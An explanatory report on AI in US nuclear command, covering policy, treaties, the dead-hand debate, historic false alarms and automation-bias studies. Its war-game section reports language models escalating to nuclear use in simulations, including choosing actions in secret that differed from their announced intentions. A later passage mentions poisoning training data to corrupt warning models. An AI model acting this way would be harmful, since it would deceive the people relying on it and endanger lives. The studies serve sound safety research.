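The posture review's commitment remains in effect. The Trump administration made an equivalent promise with Britain and France at the United Nations in October 2025, and repeated the review's commitment in the May 2026 report quoted by the Arms Control Association.

It is less certain whether the framework remains in force unchanged. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for the memorandum, and President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, Trump told officials to review the policies adopted under it and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his own AI policy. The review's outcome may not matter much for nuclear weapons, since the May 2026 report contains the same rule.

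### Does Directive 3000.09 cover nuclear weapons?

The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It also requires realistic testing, operator training and a legal review. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive that approval for an urgent military need.

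This standard is looser than requiring a human in the loop. An operator can switch on an autonomous weapon and let it choose its own targets, as long as senior officials consider the human judgment used in designing and deploying it appropriate. Liang points out that the Pentagon's phrase has never had a clear definition. The Senate committee's bill would add some detail by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control.

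The directive has no special rule for nuclear weapons and does not exempt them, so how it applies depends on what each system does. It doesn't cover a computer that assesses warnings, because the computer is not a weapon. A land-based missile would be semi-autonomous at most, because it flies to coordinates that people have chosen, and semi-autonomous weapons do not need the two senior approvals. A nuclear-armed drone that picked its own targets would need both approvals.

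The directive might not cover a machine that read its own sensors and then fired the missile force at preset targets. The Markey–Lieu bill used the same definition, so it might not have covered such a machine either. Anyone who argues that the nuclear ban is redundant therefore has to rely on the posture review. The Senate text of Slotkin's bill cites the directive only in its clause on autonomous weapons.

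### What Strategic Command has said

General Anthony Cotton gave the clearest assurance from the command that would carry out a launch. At an intelligence conference in Omaha in October 2024, he said that AI would improve decision-making but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us." In Senate testimony in March 2025, he repeated that assurance and called for more use of AI. Those positions are compatible under the posture review, which allows any amount of AI as long as a person remains involved at the critical steps.

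Slotkin's clause covers the stage after the president has decided. Cotton's promise to the Senate and the senior defense official's assurance during the Anthropic dispute were both less explicit about that stage.

These statements are good evidence of what the Pentagon intends, but they don't bind anyone. Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, works under whatever policy the president and the defense secretary set.

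### Pledges with Britain, France and China

In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States also pledged, with Britain and France, to maintain "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on using nuclear weapons. The three countries called this long-standing policy.

The State Department's February 2023 declaration on military AI asked other countries to make the pledge too, but the department dropped the nuclear sentence from the revised version that dozens of governments endorsed that November. The nuclear sentence reappeared in September 2024 in a document that about 60 countries supported at a summit in Seoul. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document.

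Washington had been asking China for something similar since at least 2023, but President Xi Jinping did not agree that year. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) quoted an expert who said, before Biden and Xi met in California that November, that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" on keeping AI away from nuclear launches. GZERO Media reported that China resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months before the two leaders met again in Lima on 16 November 2024.

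In Lima, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to a White House statement quoted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The Chinese government's written summary made the same point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that neither country had been about to hand its weapons to AI. He called human control of the decision "a good place to start," as quoted in The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

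The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the 2022 US pledge with Britain and France also covers the information behind that decision and the launch that follows. China could let software assess an incoming attack without human checks, or replace its missile crews with software, and still say truthfully that a person had decided. China had declined to endorse the broader wording in Seoul two months earlier, and may have found the narrower wording easier to accept. The statement is also a political commitment without inspections, and neither government said how the other could tell whether it was keeping its word.

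### Why the nuclear powers did not support the UN resolution

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those that voted against it. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

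UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight of their nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons. Such resolutions are not legally binding.

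France explained the western votes on behalf of all three allies in its *Explanation of vote* (2025). Its delegate said that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, then repeated the 2022 pledge almost word for word. The American vote therefore wasn't a vote against human control, and the speech is some of the best evidence that the Trump administration kept the pledge.

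The resolution goes further than the allies' pledge to keep people in control of critical actions. It covers the whole command system, and a strict reader could apply it even to software that only routes messages. It also calls for governments to publish how they carry out their policies, as far as national security allows. The United States has published the principle but has not said which actions it considers critical or how closely a person must check a machine's work.

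Russia objected to the forum, arguing that the nuclear powers should first discuss the subject among themselves, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. RSIS describes China's reasons for abstaining as similar to those of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan complained that the text ignored both dangers outside command systems and differences in how nuclear states manage their forces and disclose information about them. RSIS suspects that the states voting no also wanted to stop even a nonbinding text from creating expectations about their behavior.

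The United States had a broader objection to a separate resolution on military AI in general. In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation said that the Trump administration would reject any UN effort to assert control over AI, calling this "a gross violation of national sovereignty." Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, sees the same outlook behind the US vote on nuclear command. That is plausible, though the delegation did not give it as a reason for that vote.

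Klare also notes that the United States supported a similar resolution on military AI in 2024, so the US position on AI and weapons can evidently reverse within a year of an election.

### The Shenzhen talks of November 2026

The Trump administration was more willing to deal with China directly. In September 2026, the two governments announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," whose name uses the administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

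Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

If that account is right, the understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch would clearly count as a major military action. But being "involved" is a lower standard than having control. An officer who forwarded a computer's recommendation would be involved in the decision, and so would a president who had thirty seconds to approve it.

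The evidence for the agreement is also thin. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That phrase, also the title of Stan's 2026 report on Xi's September visit, is about AI in general and doesn't mention weapons. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

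Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, since leaders sometimes agree on things they leave out of a communiqué. But a future government would find it much harder to hold China to a Treasury secretary's televised summary than to the matching written accounts from Lima.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a four-point declaration on nuclear weapons, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces. It says that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but it does not mention AI. The three governments set no timetable for the dialogue, and Putin said that the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). If the dialogue takes place, it could cover AI in nuclear command,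 and it would satisfy Russia's demand that the nuclear powers talk among themselves first.

### What Russia and China have promised

In the Lima statement, China promised human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It has not publicly accepted the wider American wording, which also covers informing and executing that decision, and it abstained on the UN resolution.

Russia appears to have made no comparable public promise. It voted against the resolution, and the declaration Putin joined in Shenzhen doesn't mention the subject. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for launching a retaliatory strike if an attack destroyed the country's leadership. Without a pledge, the United States has no Russian commitment to cite if a Russian system that lets AI decide on a launch comes to light. The lack of a pledge doesn't show that Russia plans to let AI make that decision.

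An American statute would not change Russia's or China's obligations. It might make the American pledge more believable, because both governments could see that a president would need Congress to repeal the law, but they still could not inspect the software.

### Is the ban redundant?

Critics have a good case that the ban is redundant if it is judged only by what the Pentagon may do today. The table applies current US policy and the two proposed laws to five hypothetical systems. It assumes the Pentagon would count each step as critical.

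| Hypothetical system | Current US policy | Slotkin's clause | Senate committee's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assesses a missile warning and nobody checks it | Forbidden | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| AI orders a launch and human crews obey | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| AI enters the launch commands and officers approve each one | Allowed | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| AI fires the missiles on the president's order, without crews | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
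| A simple relay fires the missiles on the president's order, without crews | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

Current policy already rules out every use in the table that the committee's ban forbids. Slotkin's clause adds one restriction to that policy, a ban on AI that carries out a launch with human approval, but the Pentagon has given no sign of wanting such a system. Current policy also rules out some uses that neither proposal covers, most importantly unchecked AI in missile warning.

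The human-control policy has also lasted without a statute. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI within hours of taking office and changed the American vote on military AI at the UN, but his administration kept and repeated the pledge of human control. Since the policy survived that change of government, it may not need Congress to protect it.

But the policy survived because officials chose to keep it. A later president could quickly replace it, perhaps in a classified document, and other governments could not enforce the United States' pledges. To repeal a statute, a president would need majorities in both chambers of Congress and usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the debate would be at least partly public. The policy statement that Congress enacted for 2025 is just as hard to repeal, but it does not prohibit anything.

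The difference between policy and law matters most if circumstances change. An administration that believed Russia or China had automated its own launch system might want to do the same and drop the human-control policy. A ban would force it to make its case to Congress first. In peacetime, when nobody wants the forbidden system, the ban would barely constrain the Pentagon.

A narrow statute could still help officials who want to loosen the wider policy. Once Congress had banned AI from making the launch decision, a Pentagon lawyer could argue that lawmakers had considered the whole subject and chosen not to restrict AI in warning and execution. Congress could guard against this by stating in the statute that the ban does not weaken any stricter policy, or by enacting the posture review's own formula, as Schiff has proposed.

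## What is the case for and against letting a machine decide to launch?

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) suggested that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence." The president would approve a set of responses in advance, and software would then detect an attack, choose the response that fit it and order the launch. Current policy requires human control and forbids such a system, but a future administration could use their argument to drop that policy. The Senate committee's ban would put the prohibition into law.

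### The case for an American dead hand

The case for letting a machine decide starts from deterrence. A country is unlikely to strike first if it expects the other side to hit back. To hit back, the United States has to detect the attack, choose a response and send the order before the attack destroys its ability to do so. Lowther and McGiffin argue that newer weapons will leave much less than the half hour a long-range missile allows, a problem they call "attack-time compression." An engineer they quote estimates that a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and can go around radars, so the first sign of one might be the explosion. If Russia or China believed it could kill the president or cut communications before any order went out, it might decide a surprise attack was worth the risk.

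Lowther and McGiffin considered three other solutions and saw serious drawbacks in each. The United States could plan to absorb a first strike and retaliate afterward, perhaps with missiles that move by road and rail, but many Americans would die, possibly including the country's leaders. It could attack first when intelligence showed an enemy was about to strike, but they call this "antithetical to American values." Or it could station missiles close to its adversaries, so that they had as little time to respond as Washington did and might agree to arms control. That would fail if even one nuclear power refused to negotiate.

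An automatic system would let the president make the decision in peacetime, with advisers and weeks to think. That decision could easily be better than one made by the same person six minutes after waking up. The threat might also be more believable. A leader whose country has already been destroyed gains nothing by killing millions of people on the other side, so an enemy might count on that leader to hesitate. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which found that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control.

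A guarantee of retaliation could even make a crisis safer, because a president who knew that the country would hit back whatever happened would have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But this argument supports a machine that waits until nuclear weapons have exploded, whereas Lowther and McGiffin had in mind one that would respond while an attack was still on its way.

They were also less committed to the idea than their title suggests. They wrote that AI's failures "are numerous" and that a system which learns would be hard to build, because a program can play Go millions of times but cannot practice nuclear war. At one point they concluded that AI was perhaps best at decision support, helping people detect an attack and pick a prepared plan. They mostly wanted planners to take the loss of time seriously, and said that whether the country built the system was not their main concern.

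### How automatic is Perimeter?

The phrase "dead hand" comes from Perimeter, a Soviet system that Russia inherited. RAND, an American research organization, describes it as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight from national leaders, but *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a system with several human steps.

In peacetime, Soviet launch equipment could not physically carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a later order. The general secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone, and the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff probably had to join a secure conference call first.

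The preliminary command only authorized a reserve command post to issue a launch order later. The post first had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and that the country's leaders and the General Staff's main command post were gone. It could then fire command missiles that would radio the launch order straight to the silos, bypassing every commander in between. According to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, the system entered service in 1985 with three duty officers underground in the Urals and sensors that measured ground shocks, light and air pressure.

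It is unknown how much those officers could decide for themselves. According to Podvig, Soviet documents show that planners in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, to be switched on in a period of danger after warning the United States. The idea did not win enough support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command still had to judge the situation. RAND's description is compatible with this, because RAND describes officers who can launch without their leaders, not a machine that can launch by itself.

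There is less evidence about Russia today. Lowther and McGiffin cite Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, who described Perimeter as improved and working. His description doesn't establish whether a person still makes the final decision.

Perimeter is a weak precedent for the American proposal. Soviet leaders had to enable it, and it then had to detect nuclear explosions, so a false satellite warning should not have been enough to set it off. Lowther and McGiffin's system would choose a response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat, so a convincing false warning could start a war.

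### Does the United States need to respond within minutes?

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied the next month that the new weapons had changed little. Over a long route, Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives the president more warning, although its target is harder to predict. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo threatens coastal cities but cannot reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles launched from submarines near the coast could hit Washington with little warning, but the Soviet navy could have done the same in the Cold War. O'Brien also noted that President Vladimir Putin had openly described the new weapons as a way to get past American missile defenses.

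The best reason not to rush a launch is that American submarines at sea could retaliate hours or days after an attack. The United States might lose its land-based missiles by waiting, but it could still strike back.

Submarines do not solve the whole problem, because their crews need an order and the codes that come with it. If an attack killed the president and everyone able to take over, or destroyed the transmitters, the submarines could survive but receive no order to fire. O'Brien's other suggestions address this gap with mobile command posts, backup infrastructure and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air.

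He also suggested that submarines carry a "Letter of Last Resort", as British ones do, with instructions for use if the government has been destroyed. As with Lowther and McGiffin's pre-approved responses, a leader would write the instructions in advance, but the crew would judge whether the conditions had been met and could take days to do so. However, American crews would presumably need the launch codes on board, which would weaken the protection against an unauthorized launch.

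An automatic system would have a clear advantage over these measures only if an attack left nobody with the authority to order a launch but spared the weapons and the links to them. A surprise attack would make sense only if the enemy were confident of leaving nobody with that authority. Better protection for the people who can give the order makes it harder for an enemy to be that confident, without handing the decision to software.

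An adversary could also try to deceive the machine. O'Brien expects enemies to flood American sensors with misleading data before a crisis, and to damage sensors and communications once fighting starts. The software would have to tell a nuclear attack from a conventional one while losing its sources of information. He argues that Go is a poor comparison because both players can always see where the pieces are. Engineers could make the system slow to react to doubtful or missing data, but it might then fail to respond to a real attack, which is the problem it was supposed to solve. A third country might also fake an attack to start a war between two others.

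Mistakes would be permanent, so the error rate would have to be extremely low. Software that assessed 1,000 suspicious events a year and mistook one in 100,000 for an attack would start a nuclear war once a century on average. According to Podvig, Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Nobody could show by testing that AI met such a standard, because there has never been a real nuclear missile attack to test it on.

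Supporters of automation can fairly reply that people make mistakes too, and that the machine should be compared with a frightened president who has six minutes to decide. But the machine would need to prevent more deliberate attacks than it caused accidental wars. If submarines already deter a surprise attack, the machine would remove little danger and add the risk of an accidental war.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

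On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning computer. Fighter aircraft took off, but officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

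On 3 June 1980, the screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and then 220. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers doubted the warning because the numbers kept changing without any clear pattern, different command posts had different figures, and the sensors had picked up nothing. A faulty chip in a communications computer had put numbers into messages in place of zeros. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

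On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported one missile launched from the United States and, within minutes, several more. Its computer classified them as a missile attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But operators also looked at the satellite's picture and saw no launch. Petrov reported that the alarm was false. Investigators later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

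Podvig recounts that Petrov had other reasons for doubt. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in such a tense year, and he expected a real one to involve far more than a handful of missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had given false alarms before.

Engineers could build some of these checks into a machine. A program that compared the warning with the original sensor data might have rejected the American alarms, and one that waited for radar to confirm the satellite warning might have rejected the Soviet one. Programming Petrov's sense of what a real attack would look like is much harder. A rule to ignore small attacks would have worked in 1983, but an enemy who knew the rule could use a few missiles to destroy the command posts first.

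Podvig calls the danger in the Petrov incident "somewhat exaggerated", because the alarm had apparently gone automatically to the General Staff, where officers would probably have recognized it as false without Petrov's report. They would probably have done no more than send the preliminary command and wait for explosions. Several layers of people and a procedure that allowed delay protected the Soviet Union, and an automatic launch on warning would remove both.

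In another Soviet incident, in the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 missile command centers an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognized the mistake. People who are willing to doubt an order could also ignore a genuine one, which is part of the case for automation. These incidents are reassuring partly because people caught the errors in time, but they do not prove that people always will.

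### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have put large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries with nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the best-known study of 2026, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

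The models led two fictional superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions were described in words and ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the program replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only the affected player knew. Twelve of the 21 games had a stated deadline.

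At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Three-quarters of the games escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule pushed a lesser nuclear action to the top of the scale.

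No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. After one side took a nuclear action, including threats, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Payne adds in a plain-language summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), that the models showed little horror at nuclear war even though the game had reminded them of its consequences.

Those figures partly reflect how Payne counted. In the average game, the two sides made about 31 choices in total. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, almost half of games would still include it. That doesn't explain a rate of 95%, but it shows why a rate per game will look far more alarming than a rate per decision.

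*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured single decisions. Its researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, gave eight American and Chinese models 76 crisis scenarios with real countries in the main role. The models chose between no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, and a nuclear threat or attack. Each model answered every version of every question five times.

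Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, appearing in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. Answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference could reflect the countries' actual policies.

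Models launched much more often in a much harsher game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) told nine models that their leaders expected them to win, and let them destroy an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The earlier rounds were scripted, so each model made only the final choice. Each combination of model, language and scenario was run 30 times. Several models launched almost every time. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. Telling it to write out its analysis in English raised the English rate to 93%.

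GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so its results show how much depends on the game.

| Study | GPT-5.2's situation | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long crisis without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | Every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice among five options, for a real country | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | One choice in English, with victory guaranteed and no possible retaliation | Every run |

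League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found the same sensitivity in a small test. Their AI players controlled two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times and could not tell whether the objective or something else about their game explained the difference from Payne's results.

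*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera, Schneider and four colleagues, tested five older models in simulated conflicts. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

### What the games say about a real launch system

The games are good at exposing failures. Payne's study gives officials who hear that a model is cautious a reason to ask how it behaves with a deadline, and Touchent's gives them a reason to test it in other languages. Jensen and colleagues show that asking a model once reveals little about what it will recommend the next time. Any of these weaknesses would be a good reason not to let such a model order a launch.

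The simulations cannot show how likely a real system would be to start a war. Their designers chose the goals, rules and available actions, and depending on those choices, nuclear weapons were used in anywhere from almost none of the runs to all of them. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their results do not show whether the models were more or less aggressive than officials would have been. They also warn that their findings apply to the versions they tested, and that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools might behave differently.

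The games also test a different task from the one a dead hand would perform. Payne's players had to decide whether to escalate against an opponent whose actions they could see, whereas a dead hand would have to work out whether an attack was happening, probably with narrower software than a chatbot. The false alarms are better evidence about that task, while the games are more useful for predicting the advice a language model might give in a crisis.

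A good result in a war game would not prove that a system was safe either. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that open-ended war games can serve as stress tests but cannot replace a safety case, which is a documented, auditable argument that a system is safe for a particular use. A model that avoided escalation in 1,000 games could still fail in a crisis that nobody had thought to simulate.

### Does anyone in the United States advocate automated launch now?

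Lowther and McGiffin's seven-year-old essay is still the main American text in favor of letting a machine decide to launch. Some current writers who want more AI in nuclear work reject the idea. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, thinks AI could help people understand how crises escalate, but says "responsible actors cannot cede to a computer the decision to employ" nuclear weapons. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) also opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions, although the company promotes AI for national security.

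Payne goes further and writes that "no one proposes that LLMs [large language models] should make nuclear decisions". That does not rule out support for automated launch, which would not need a language model. Supporters may also have little reason to speak publicly while the Pentagon's stated policy is against it, and the public would not see any classified proposal.

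## Can AI shape a launch decision that a human makes?

Hardly anyone in the United States openly argues for letting a machine order a nuclear launch, so a ban on it may address the less likely danger. In the more likely case, a president orders a launch within minutes, relying on what software has filtered, assessed or recommended. Slotkin's clause does not cover those earlier uses of software, and the Senate committee's ban probably doesn't either.

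An article in War on the Rocks, a national security site, argues that preventing a "Skynet" scenario, in which AI takes control of the weapons, does little to reduce the real risk of an unintended launch. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that they need it to keep up.

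The military has only begun to use AI this way in nuclear operations. According to a workshop report by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025), the AI already in the command system is used mainly for early warning and signal processing. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

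But AI built for conventional war could also affect a nuclear decision. The Pentagon has a plan called Joint All-Domain Command and Control to connect sensors and commanders across the armed services and use AI to organize and analyze the data. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), one of the plan's five lines of effort is to bring in nuclear command, control and communications. A president could then end up relying on an intelligence tool that nobody had certified for nuclear use.

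### How AI advice could go wrong

The most obvious danger is that a model will give a false warning, because no one has data from a real nuclear missile attack to train it on. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely here. Engineers can train a model on simulated attacks, but it will learn their assumptions about how an enemy would behave.

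Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), expects AI to fail badly in a nuclear crisis because it copes poorly with situations unlike its training data. He is especially worried about a system that works well for years in peacetime, so that its operators stop checking it. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, points out that software that correctly detects a launch may still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat. The missile could be part of a test or on its way to another country.

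AI could also narrow the president's options. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the "triage trap" and distinguishes it from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several options but gives too much weight to the one the software recommends, whereas in the triage trap the software has removed the other options before the commander sees them. A program that ranked strike plans by speed and expected damage might never show the president the option of waiting, because waiting isn't a strike plan. The article attributes the problem more to institutions that reward speed and apparent certainty than to the software.

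Too much information could be just as harmful. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

Having more options can weaken restraint. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, argues that armies sometimes hold back because they cannot find and attack every lawful target. For example, human analysts might identify 100 targets in a year, while an AI system might produce 50 in a day. The argument is about conventional war, but nuclear planning could change in a similar way. If software could draft plans for a limited nuclear strike in seconds, it would remove a delay that now gives people time to reconsider.

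Errors are harder to see once software has merged data from many sensors. In June 1980, officers doubted a false warning partly because screens at different command posts showed different numbers of missiles. A program that combined those numbers into one estimate could have hidden the disagreement. It could also count one fault twice if two of its feeds came from the same source. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* quotes Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warning that such merging "may create false confidence". The error would also be hard to trace because, as *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) notes, people can only infer a machine-learning model's reasoning.

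An enemy could cause such errors on purpose, by poisoning the training data or feeding the sensors false signals. Operators usually notice when an enemy jams a radar, because the picture gets worse. If an enemy corrupted the model instead, every sensor could work and the screen could look normal.

The last danger is pressure to act at machine speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the war with Iran, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot, but that AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or days. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes him and describes an Army test in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

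Faster analysis by AI should give a president more time to decide, because a missile's flight time stays the same. Pressure to decide quickly would come from commanders who used the saved minutes to act sooner, or who feared that an enemy with AI could act first. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that fear of falling behind could push a country to automate more of its forces or to adopt a policy of launching on warning.

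### Do people defer to the machine?

Most of these dangers are worse if people trust AI too readily. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it came from a machine.

Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot missiles killed three people, partly because the system's automated identification failed and crews habitually relied on its automatic settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, whose experiment is described below, write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this identification under extreme stress.

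*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, responded to advice. After five practice rounds, each person played ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds in each to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then gave advice, and the person could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was correct.

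People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those with a modest background, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But some people changed from a wrong answer to a right one, so these figures don't measure how often trusting the AI led to a mistake.

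The later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), did measure mistakes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They analyzed the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of those rounds and the comparison group in 9.0%.

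Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. West Point's training may explain the gap, though the study could not prove it. Even the cadets sometimes followed the AI when it was wrong, on a task where they could see the answer for themselves.

Participants failed to follow correct advice far more often, in about 45% of rounds in both groups, but that figure probably overstates distrust. Kahn and colleagues counted people who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, though they acknowledge that some may simply have been confident. They say they analyzed only rounds in which the AI disagreed with the person, yet they count 516 such rounds for the cadets, who had only about 520 easy rounds with AI advice in total. The cadet and the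 AI therefore probably already agreed in some of the rounds counted as rejections.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. That is sensible if the testing was good, but any AI in a nuclear warning system would come with a similar assurance. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors with software that is always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies, so officers might find it hardest to doubt a warning system that had been right for 20 years.

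Other military studies have found little sign of automation bias. According to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

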